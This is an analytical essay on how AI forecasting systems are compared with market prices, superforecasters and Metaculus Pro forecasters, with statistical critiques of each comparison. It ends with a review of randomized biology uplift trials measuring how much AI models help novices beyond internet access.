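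The forecasters saw an older price, which was less accurate than the due-date price. On 3,175 questions where both prices are known, the due-date price has a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. Adding the difference of 0.0076 to C gives 0.0845, or an index of 70.93. This is the price-copying score, which a forecaster would get by repeating the price in the prompt.

| Forecast | Average difference from the due-date price | Score after adding C | Brier Index |
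|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | 0.0549 | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | 0.0596 | 75.6 |
| Due-date price | 0 | 0.0769 | 72.26 |
| Price shown in the prompt | +0.0076 | 0.0845 | 70.93 |
| Always answering 50% | +0.1731 | 0.2500 | 50.0 |

Cassi AI is a company whose system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It scores 76.6, compared with 50 for a constant guess, but copying the price in the prompt would achieve 85% of its reduction in Brier score relative to that guess. The other 15% is still substantial, amounting to a skill score of 35% against the price shown and 29% against the due-date price. The system's lead of 0.022 in Brier score over the due-date price is well within the range that Foresight Arena considers realistic against a good market.

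Of the 273 entries on the Tournament leaderboard, 204 score no better than the market price they could have copied, and 239 score no better than the market price on the due date.

These reference points rarely accompany the scores. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI with the human panel, when both had seen the market price. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cites ForecastBench as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance", without saying how either compares with the price. Including that comparison would not change the ranking. *Beyond Brier*, an unreviewed preprint, points out that subtracting the market's error from everyone's score on the same questions changes the scores but not their order. The score a forecaster would get by copying the price does help readers judge how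 much a position on the leaderboard is worth.

### Testing 527 entries against the price

Dominus also tested whether chance could explain each entry's difference from the market price. For each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, Dominus redrew the questions at random 2,000 times and recalculated the average difference, to see how much it depended on which questions were included. Tested individually, 437 entries were significantly worse than the price, and two were significantly better, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017).

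With so many tests, a few entries will beat the price by chance. If the 90 entries that weren't clearly worse than the price were all exactly as good as it, about two would still test as significantly better, which matches the number that did. Dominus therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings, here to 5%. The method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank k at which the p-value is no larger than 0.05 × k/527, and counts every result up to that rank as significant. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

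The correction increased the number of losers from 437 to 442 because its limit rises with the number of entries that pass. With 442 passing, the limit is about 0.042, which is looser than the uncorrected test's 0.025 in each direction. A lone winner would need a p-value below 0.000095. Redrawing the questions 2,000 times can't produce a p-value below 0.0005, so a lone winner could not have passed, however good it was. More redraws wouldn't have helped Cassi's system, though, because its p-value of 0.004 is far above 0.000095.

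Among 527 entries, luck alone would often produce a lead like Cassi's, so the lead doesn't prove that Cassi's system beats the market price. The system may still be better than the price, so the absence of proven winners is weaker evidence that no system beats it than it seems.

Dominus argues that the two leaders should be judged by their uncorrected p-values, because other people had already picked them out before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the institute recruited for their earlier records, but much less so for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it had come top on largely the same market questions. The winner's curse therefore applies to Cassi's system as it does to the best of 20 prompts. There is moderate evidence, from only 57 questions, that the superforecasters beat the market price. The evidence that Cassi's system also beat it is somewhat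 weaker than its p-value suggests.

Dominus describes the many losing entries as losing to the price they were shown, but the test compares them with the more accurate due-date price. An entry that exactly copied the older price it was shown would be 0.0076 behind on average, and over thousands of questions that could count as significantly worse. Which price is the fair baseline depends on whether the entry can look up the latest one. The institute told Dominus that it uses the due-date price because Tournament systems have tools. A system that can search the web can find that price, but a model that has only its prompt can't.

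The 527 entries also come from all the forecast files the institute has published since 2024, so they include many older models with basic prompts. Their failure to beat a market is little evidence about how the best current systems would do. The institute doesn't appear to have published a reply to the post.

### What the price is worth to a model

ForecastBench runs its own standard models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. This is a much cleaner comparison than one between different systems, because only the price changes. Across 30 such runs and 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts, Dominus found that the price improved the score in 29 runs, by a median of 15.66 index points. The median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%.

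Even when given the market price, these models scored below the 70.93 they would have got by copying it. Their Brier score improved from about 0.235 without the price to 0.102 with it, while copying the price would have brought it to 0.085. They got almost nine tenths of the improvement that copying would have given, and lost the rest by departing from the price.

Departing from the price is especially risky on this benchmark because half of the market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If the price is 2% and that is the true probability, answering 10% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0064. Even a perfect forecaster would gain little over a price of 2%, except in the rare cases where the event happens.

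The gain of about 16 points doesn't apply to systems like Cassi's. The standard models work from simple prompts without access to news, so the price is nearly all the current information they have. A system that searches the web would forecast better than these models when neither sees the price, and would presumably gain less from seeing it. No one has published paired runs, with and without the price, for the outside entrants.

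Showing models the market price also makes progress between them harder to see, because an old model that copies the price scores about as well as a new one that copies it. Bastani and colleagues estimated in October 2025 that the best models' Brier scores on market questions were improving by 0.015 a year when the models saw the price, and by 0.036 a year when they didn't. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, still had the best market score that October, ahead of several newer models.

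Both versions of the test are useful, because only some users can look up a market price. According to Dominus, the institute plans to retire its Baseline leaderboard. Organizations whose questions no market covers would then have less information for judging AI forecasters.

### Why resembling the price doesn't prove copying

GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. This does not prove that the model copied the prices, because forecasts can differ meaningfully from prices and still correlate this highly when prices range from near 0 to near 100%. If the prices have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, forecasts that scatter around them by about 4 points, independently of the price, will also have a correlation of 0.994.

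The other evidence about GPT-4.5 is stronger. It submitted exactly the price it had been given on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point. It also had no access to news that could have led it to the same answers independently. Bastani and colleagues concluded that it was simply copying the price, which is hard to dispute.

The evidence that outside entrants copied the market price is less clear. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, and that one anonymous system near the top of the leaderboard was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions. But when the price of an unlikely event is 1%, a system that reaches 1% through its own research can't be distinguished from one that copied the price. A system may also read the price, investigate the question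 and decide that the market is right. One of the superforecasters did this, writing, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) argues that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or merely combine market prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the criticism is fair. The paper cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system only matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. In its written reasoning for one meeting, the system cited heavy reliance on market-based trackers. This kind of explanation is more informative than a correlation between forecasts and market prices, although a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

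Cassi's system can't have got its score just by copying the price in the prompt, since that scores 70.93. But it could in principle have relied on better prices from other markets, because a question from a thinly traded market may have a close equivalent on a busier one. To test this, the institute could run each leading system with the real price, with no price, and with a deliberately altered price. A system whose forecasts followed the altered price would be relying on the prompt, while one that ignored it would be getting its forecasts from elsewhere.

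### How the index falls while the forecasts stay fixed

The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April 2026, when Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quoted it, to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. Their average difference from the price was still −0.0173, but C, which the institute adds to everyone's score, had risen from 0.056 to 0.077 because the market did worse on newly resolved questions. With a larger C, the same difference gives a lower index. The score for copying the due-date price fell from 76.31 to 72.26 for the same reason.

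The gaps between index scores change too. The superforecasters were 3.99 index points above the due-date price in April and 3.34 above it in August, although their lead in Brier score was the same.

This makes comparisons across dates misleading. The best AI system scored 75.8 in April, slightly below the due-date price at the time. Cassi's system scored 76.6 in August, well above the due-date price at that point. The two scores differ by only 0.8 points, but with April's value of C, Cassi's system would have scored about 81.5, an improvement of about 5.7 points. Publishing the average difference from the price alongside the index, as Dominus recommends, would prevent this confusion.

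The average difference adjusts perfectly for question difficulty only if a forecaster's lead over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that, on average, entries do relatively better when the price is near 50% and relatively worse when it is near 0 or 100%. The gap between these two groups of questions is 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead, so an unusual mix of questions could distort a score badly. This seems to have had little effect on the superforecasters' score. The gap is only 0.013 for strong forecasters, and correcting for the mix of questions changes the superforecasters' lead from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

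### How far a market is ahead of a simple rule

The market price is a demanding baseline on ForecastBench, but in some fields a simple rule does almost as well. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) compared markets with polls and statistical models in *Prediction Without Markets*, using thousands of American football and baseball games and about 100 films. For football, the crudest model used only home advantage and gave every home team a 58% chance of winning. A second model added the two teams' recent records:

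Chance that home team A beats team B = 0.58 + (R_A − R_B)/2

Here R_A and R_B are the two teams' win rates over their last 16 games. If the home team had won 75% of those games and the visitors 50%, the model would give the home team a 70.5% chance of winning.

Goel and colleagues also used each method to predict the final difference in points, and measured the root mean squared error of the predictions. The betting markets' error was 13.3 points. The last two columns below give the proportion by which the markets' error was smaller than each alternative's.

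| Alternative to the market | Its error, in points | Reduction in root mean squared error | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home advantage alone | 14.5 | 8% | 16% |
| Home advantage and team records | 13.7 | 3% | 6% |
| Average forecast from an online contest | 13.4 | 1% | 1% |

Goel and colleagues emphasised that the market only slightly outperformed the model with team records. For film revenues, the market's lead over a simple model was about 6%. The researchers concluded that anyone considering a prediction market should weigh its cost against a possibly modest benefit.

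Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) argues that the same football result can also be seen as large. Adding the teams' records reduced the error by 0.8 points, and moving from that model to the market reduced it by another 0.4. The market's extra information therefore helped half as much as knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. In the film comparison, the market's 6% improvement was over a model that could already distinguish a blockbuster from a small independent film, because it included how many screens a film would open on and how often people were searching for it.

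Alexander adds that leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, so even a big advance in forecasting skill would remove little of the total error. This limits the Brier Index, which for yes-or-no questions is 100 minus the root mean squared error in percentage points. The football markets had an error of 46 percentage points when predicting the winner, which gives an index of 54. The markets in ForecastBench scored 72, but half of their questions were nearly settled when the forecasters saw them, so the gap doesn't show that the football markets were far worse.

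The two sides draw different conclusions about AI. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), Daniel Reeves, who worked on the 2010 study, compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather and expects AI to become only slightly better than the best humans. Alexander puts the chance that AI will far surpass them at about 70%. The football data give Reeves some support, because Goel and colleagues couldn't reduce the market's error below 13.3 by correcting its predictions for biases towards particular teams. But when a market is only slightly more accurate than a simple model, we can't tell from that comparison whether both are close to the limit of what anyone can predict or both lack the same important information.

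## Comparisons with human forecasters

Market prices are an indirect human baseline because they come from people's trades, but researchers who claim that AI forecasts at a human level usually compare it with people's own forecasts. The result depends heavily on which people they choose. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, cites average Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.146 for pooled superforecasters and 0.195 for the pooled users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. On comparable questions, a system that scored 0.17 would have a score 13% lower than the public's and 16% higher than the superforecasters'.

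### One forecaster against many

The number of forecasters on each side also matters. Averaging several forecasts cancels the errors that the forecasters don't share. Suppose every forecaster's probability typically misses the best possible one by 15 percentage points, which adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to the Brier score. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, averaging k forecasts reduces the added error to

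0.0225 × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Language models probably share more of their mistakes than people do, because they learn from much the same text and read the same news. The table below therefore uses invented error correlations of 0.7 between models and 0.4 between people.

| Contest | AI's added error | Humans' added error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model against one person | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | Tie |
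| One model against ten people | 0.0225 | 0.0104 | Humans ahead by 0.012 |
| Ten models against one person | 0.0164 | 0.0225 | AI ahead by 0.006 |
| Ten models against ten people | 0.0164 | 0.0104 | Humans ahead by 0.006 |

All the forecasters in this example are equally accurate on their own. A researcher could still report a tie, a human win or an AI win, depending on how many forecasters were on each side.

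Real crowds are also hard to beat. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, an analysis of Metaculus's early-2026 tournament for forecasting bots, the site's pooled forecast has ranked among its ten best forecasters in every two-year period since 2016. So a system that loses to the crowd may still be better than nearly everyone in it, and "human-level" could mean matching either the crowd or an individual forecaster.

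### The claims of 2024

In 2024, four papers claimed that language models could rival or beat human crowds at forecasting. FutureSearch criticised all four that September. It acknowledged a conflict of interest, because much of the company's work would be obsolete if a simple program around a language model could forecast that well. But most of its criticisms rest on the papers' own numbers, so they don't depend on trusting the company.

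Most of the papers used backtests, in which a system forecasts questions that have already resolved and is meant to see only information from before the outcome. This lets researchers get hundreds of results without waiting months. But later information can reach the system through its training data or search results, giving it help that the human forecasters didn't have.

FutureSearch considered *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, by Danny Halawi and colleagues, by far the best of the four. Their system searched for news and had an average Brier score of 0.179, against 0.149 for the human crowd. Its skill relative to the crowd was therefore −20%, though it achieved 70% of the crowd's improvement over always answering 50%. The abstract describes the system as nearing the crowd, but elsewhere the paper describes beating an unskilled baseline by more than 0.02 as a large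 margin. By that standard, the system's deficit of 0.03 against the crowd seems large too.

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 language models and reported that it was statistically no different from a human crowd's, but they had only 31 questions. They also tested for equivalence, which is better than just failing to find a difference because researchers must say how large a gap they would still count as a tie. Their limit was a difference of 0.081 in Brier score. The human crowd scored 0.19 and always answering 50% scores 0.25, so those two would also count as a tie. So would superforecasters and the public on Good Judgment Open, whose scores differed by 0.049.

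Nine of the 12 models had no internet access, so the median forecast would usually miss recent developments. It would be surprising if it really matched the accuracy of a crowd that could read the news.

Elvis Hsieh and colleagues used a weaker human standard in *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting*. On 15 April 2024, they collected questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and kept those that resolved within two weeks. FutureSearch argues that many of these markets probably had little trading, and cites a 2023 comparison in which Metaculus was noticeably more accurate than Manifold on the same questions. Matching a thinly traded Manifold market might therefore mean matching the opinions of a few people who had spent little time on the question.

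The timing also favoured the system. Hsieh and colleagues used Manifold's prices from 15 April but ran their system later, relying on Google's date filter to hide newer pages. FutureSearch calls that filter unreliable. Even a small leak could matter, because recent news is valuable. Dominus found that market prices on ForecastBench improved by 0.0076 in Brier score over about ten days.

### Correcting only the model's forecasts

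Long Phan and colleagues made the boldest claim of the four in *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. Their system used two prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o and a basic search. It beat the Metaculus crowd only after Platt scaling, which they didn't apply to the crowd's forecasts. The scaling improved the system's Brier score by 0.0065, from 0.0047 worse than the crowd's to 0.0018 better.

The crowd would have needed only a little over a quarter of the model's improvement to regain the lead. Pooled forecasts are good candidates for this kind of correction because averaging can make them too cautious. Suppose two people start from even odds, see independent evidence and each arrive at 70%. Their combined evidence supports odds of (0.7/0.3)² = 5.4 to 1, or a probability of 84%, but their average is still 70%. Moving the average further from 50% would bring it closer to 84%.

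The Metaculus crowd may have needed less stretching than this, or even none, since its members share much of their evidence. The fair test, which FutureSearch suggests, is to apply the same post-processing to the human forecasts and see whether the model still outperforms them.

The lead was also too small to be strong evidence. Phan and colleagues found a gap of 0.0018 on 177 questions, while Li and colleagues couldn't detect a gap of 0.004 between two models on about 1,500 questions. FutureSearch adds that the test data were contaminated and that, according to Halawi, the result did not seem to hold on another set of questions.

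A later backtest found a similarly narrow lead over superforecasters, a much stronger group. In 2025, the investment firm Bridgewater reported that its AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters (lower is better). Bridgewater reasonably described this 0.003 lead as equal performance. The system statistically corrects its forecasts, so a strict comparison would try the same correction on the superforecasters' median. On questions from busy prediction markets, the AIA Forecaster did worse than the market price, but combining its forecasts with the price worked better than using the price alone.

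### A panel from July 2024

The superforecasters on ForecastBench are a frozen baseline, meaning researchers measured them once, in July 2024, and have compared later systems with that result. The systems now on the leaderboard have answered later questions, and often none of the questions the superforecasters answered.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably reached parity with this panel. It tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, and got one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is below the usual 0.05 threshold, so the institute calls the systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

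A high p-value may mean that two forecasters are equally good or that there are too few questions to tell them apart. Google DeepMind's p-value of 0.14 would fall to about 0.015 if the gap stayed the same and the amount of data quadrupled, so the system would become distinguishable from the superforecasters without getting any worse. An equivalence test with a much narrower limit than Schoenegger's would be more informative. The institute could state in advance that a gap of up to, say, 0.005 counts as parity, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit.

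The institute concludes that the results fit parity better than AI superiority. It cautions that they may change as more questions resolve and that the comparison with the 2024 panel becomes less reliable over time.

ForecastBench compares the AI systems and the human panel on different questions from different periods, using the market price as a common reference. By that measure, Cassi's system is 0.0047 ahead of the panel on market questions. Judging from Dominus's p-values for each against the market, this lead is only about 0.4 standard errors. The comparison also assumes that the markets were equally accurate in both periods on questions of the same difficulty. If they had become worse by 0.005, Cassi's lead would vanish. If AI traders had made them better, the true lead would be larger than the measured one.

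The case for AI is stronger on dataset questions. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the institute's preliminary leaderboard. Until very recently, only one had. The 17 results aren't independent, because some teams have several entries (the top three all came from one company, Torchcast) and because every entry is compared with the same estimate of the superforecasters' skill. If that estimate is too low, all 17 entries rank higher relative to the superforecasters than they should.

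The institute promised a new panel for autumn 2026, which would settle much of this, but no results seem to have appeared by the end of November. On 19 November, Astral Codex Ten was still citing the July comparison to support its claim that AI equals or beats the best humans.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, argues that the 2024 panel doesn't represent how superforecasters normally work. They usually discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives, but the panel worked largely alone and revised little.

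Good Judgment makes a good point about teams, citing randomized trials from the original forecasting tournaments in which teams did better than individuals. Taking the panel's median provides the benefit of pooling, but it can't replace a discussion in which one member points out a fact that the others missed.

The point about revising forecasts is weaker, because ForecastBench also scores AI systems on forecasts they cannot revise after a deadline. The panel may still have had a small disadvantage, because superforecasters who answered well before the deadline would have missed several days of news. Market prices improved over ten days by more than Cassi's lead over the panel.

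The missing teamwork matters to a government that already employs a team of superforecasters, but for most organisations such a team is not a realistic alternative. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch's system costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

Good Judgment also objects to the questions. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases help a great deal with both, so these questions may not test the kind of judgment the institute says market questions often require. This doesn't make the AI systems' results wrong, but it limits how far they apply to questions with little data, such as whether a new government will survive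 its first crisis.

Another objection is that AI gets many attempts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes a respondent to one of the institute's surveys pointing out that, with enough evaluations, some system will eventually pass the panel by chance. If ten systems were exactly as good as the panel and all their scores were equally noisy, at least one system would rank above the panel about 91% of the time. The first time a system passes the panel is weak evidence that AI has become better.

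The survey came out in February 2026, five months before the parity report, so the critics' objections were not a reaction to the result. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the panel by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). Some superforecasters expected an early AI win partly because they thought the benchmark's design favoured AI.

Good Judgment's evidence that superforecasters are still ahead is less convincing. Its main example is the US Federal Reserve's rate cut in September 2025, which superforecasters had forecast with 100% probability, while the market probability was in the low 90s. Moving from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score on that question by 0.0064, but one question is very little evidence, especially when Good Judgment, which sells the forecasts, chose it.

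### Bots against Metaculus's Pros

Good Judgment says it would prefer a fresh, continuing contest between people and AI. Metaculus has run something close to this since 2024, with new human forecasts each time. In its early 2026 tournament, bots answered 297 scored questions, and ten Metaculus Pro Forecasters answered 99 of them. Nobody knew the outcomes when they made their forecasts, and the bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

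Metaculus chose a team of ten bots by their results on the questions that the Pros didn't answer. This matters because choosing the bots by their results on the shared questions would have given them the benefit of the winner's curse. It then pooled each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the two teams on each question:

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened ÷ Pro team's probability for it)

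A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The table's last column converts each average back into a ratio. In the second quarter of 2025, for example, the probability the bots gave the actual outcome was typically 82% of the probability the Pros gave it.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' probability relative to the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
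| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 99.7% |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Its interval in the table is estimated from the reported two-sided p-value of 0.935.

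The bots showed no clear progress against the Pros until mid-2025, but had nearly caught up by Spring 2026. The intervals for Q2 2025 and Spring 2026 are far from overlapping, so luck probably doesn't explain the gain. In July 2026, Good Judgment still cited the Pros' lead "by a large margin" in all of Metaculus's contests, which was fair for 2025 but not for Spring 2026.

The last two rows do not establish further progress. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.784 for the change from −1.25 to −0.26, and the summer score is the less certain of the two. The p-values for the two seasons aren't directly comparable, because the spring value of 0.247 is one-sided. Its two-sided equivalent would be about 0.49.

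The results also don't prove a tie. In Spring, the difference between the teams had a standard deviation of about 18 points across questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points, Metaculus would need around 1,650 shared questions, or about 17 seasons of the same size. At three seasons a year, this would take more than five years, and the bots would have changed completely by then.

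In Spring, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if each side were equally likely to win any question. The average difference in score was still close to zero, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins than the Pros' wins. A forecaster can win more often without being more accurate. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and one forecaster says 90% while another says 95%. The second forecaster wins nine times out of ten, by 5.4 points, and loses the tenth time by 69 points, so the first is ahead by about two points on average.

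A live contest keeps the human baseline up to date, but the human forecasters may be using AI too. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) notes that top forecasters already use it for research. If the Pros do so, better models help both teams, and the gap between them understates how much AI has improved relative to people working without it. One advantage of an older baseline, such as the 2024 panel, is that its forecasters had access to weaker models.

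### Ten bots, one bot or all of them

The near tie in Summer 2026 was between the Pros and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson also pooled all 274 bots, and that team scored −12.08 against the same Pros, slightly worse than the ten-bot team had scored in the first season two years earlier. One could report that the gap had almost closed or that it had not narrowed, depending on which team represents AI.

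The score of −0.26 shows what the best available systems can do together, and is the fairer comparison with ten people whom Metaculus selected for their track records. The score of −12.08 is closer to what someone would get by pooling bots without checking their quality. Pooling reduces errors that forecasters don't share, but it can't make up for adding many who are much worse.

Small teams of good bots gain from pooling their forecasts. In Spring, the top bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Performance fell as teams grew beyond ten and levelled off at around 50 bots. The best open-source bot that season combined several leading models, including xAI's Grok, which its builder included because its errors had a low correlation with the others'. This is consistent with the formula at the start, which implies that adding a member that makes different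 mistakes helps a team more than adding another good one that makes the same mistakes.

The Pros looked much stronger when Metaculus ranked people and bots individually. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in Spring. Four of the ten did so in Summer, when Pros held six of the top ten places. These rankings are compatible with the near tie between the teams, because a team of bots can match a team of people if the bots' errors differ enough, even when the best individuals are people.

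Four Pros beat all 274 bots, but most of the bots had no realistic chance of a top place, so a fairer comparison is with the ten best. If ten Pros and ten bots were equally good and their scores were independent, Pros would take all of the top four places about 4% of the time. The scores weren't independent, though. In Spring, and presumably in Summer, the Pros could see each other's forecasts and discuss each question in the comments, while no bot could see the other bots' forecasts. A Pro's individual score therefore reflects some of the group's knowledge, and some of the Pros' individual lead may come from teamwork.

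Comparisons can also use language models without elaborate scaffolds to represent AI. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that models using its standard prompt would pass the site's wider community by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. The near tie in the summer involved pooled forecasts from the best specialised bots, so it doesn't show that the projection about the Pros came true a year early. In the spring, the best of Metaculus's standard bots finished 18th out of 173.

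### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Hindustan Times reports that AIs also took second and fifth place out of hundreds of entrants, with people third and fourth. In the previous Cup, people had finished first and second. Taken alone, this contest suggests that AI was now ahead of people, while the Pro contest from the same summer suggests that the best people were still ahead of every individual bot.

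Metaculus chose the Pros for their forecasting records, but anyone can enter the Cup. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes the Cup as a contest between top humans and AIs, though the Hindustan Times notes that its entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

Many Cup entrants also answer only a few questions, which makes a high rank easier to get. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, shows this by ranking Metaculus's standard bots twice, once among all entrants and once among those who forecast more than 75% of the questions.

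| Cup | Bot's rank | All entrants | Entrants who forecast most questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th | 551 (top 7%) | 51 (top 73%) |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd | 539 (top 4%) | 42 (top 55%) |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd | 1,130 (top 3%) | 54 (top 61%) |

The bot in the last row beat 97% of the field but scored below the median of the people who took the contest seriously. This problem affects any claim that a system is in the "top 3% of forecasters", but not the win of the AI that came first in September, which beat the serious entrants too.

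The scoring also differs. The Cup gives the most points to forecasters who are closest to the right answer for the longest time, while the Pro contest scores each forecast once, when the question closes. A bot can easily answer soon after a question opens and check the news every day for four months, which is hard for people with other jobs. The Cup therefore partly measures speed and persistence, which are real advantages of AI but not the same as better judgment at a given moment.

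The Cup has only about 50 questions, so luck probably had a large effect on the order of the top five. In the Spring bot tournament, the scores of the ten best bots had confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide after 297 questions, and Metaculus couldn't clearly separate the bots from one another. With 50 questions and similar variation, the intervals would be about 21 points wide. Telling the Future calls such successes "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions", even though its writer works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the Spring Cup.

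Luck is unlikely to fully explain the bot's win, however. Its developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. When the Hindustan Times reported his win, the same bot was also leading a separate, AI-only Metaculus tournament.

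## Biology trials and the internet-only control group

Unlike the forecasting contests, which compare AI systems with people, trials in biology compare people who have an AI system with similar people who don't. AI developers and governments worry that a language model could help someone with little training misuse biology, so they want to know how much it adds to what such a person could already do.

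In the standard randomized trial, the control group has only the internet, while the treatment group also has one or more AI systems. Both groups attempt the same tasks, in writing or in a laboratory, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had AI. According to OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a model can produce dangerous information, but the internet already contains a lot of it, so OpenAI measures the risk from a model as an improvement over existing resources.

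### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The 76 people in the control arm could use the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The preregistered main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks.

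Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed it. The risk ratio, which is the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18.

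Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a companion survey, experts and superforecasters predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. The tasks were much harder than the researchers or forecasters expected, which left the trial with little statistical power. The main result was no significant difference, but the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

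The other outcomes mostly favour the AI group, which had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest difference in the core sequence was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Only the second comparison is statistically significant, but the first deserves more weight because access to AI may have affected who kept attending, so excluding people loses some of the protection of random assignment.

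After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences between tasks and between participants. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the core tasks, the estimate was 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

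The estimates of 0.79 and 1.42 come from the same trial and don't contradict each other. The lower one depends on nine successes. The higher one is more informative because it uses everyone's results on every task, although Hong and colleagues chose the method afterwards and its interval includes the possibility of no effect. For novices using models from mid-2025, a modest benefit seems likely and an effect above 2.6 times seems unlikely.

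### Smaller trials and written tests

OpenAI's trial, published in January 2024, gave written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had studied some biology at university. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, on a scale from 1 to 10. Neither gain was significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, though it notes that a test of total accuracy alone would have given a significant result. The experts' larger gain doesn't show that experts benefit more, because they had a special version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

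In 2025, Anthropic ran written planning trials for its Claude 4 models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people worked for up to two days, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Claude, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical errors. Results like these were part of the reason Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter protections. The Future of Life Institute listed no such trial for six other developers, although one of them, OpenAI, had tested GPT-4 in 2024.

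Laboratory trials before the one by Hong and colleagues were tiny. In a 2024 pilot at Anthropic, eight people attempted fairly basic tasks, and everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. The pilot found no evidence of uplift, but the internet-only group did so well that AI had little room to improve the results.

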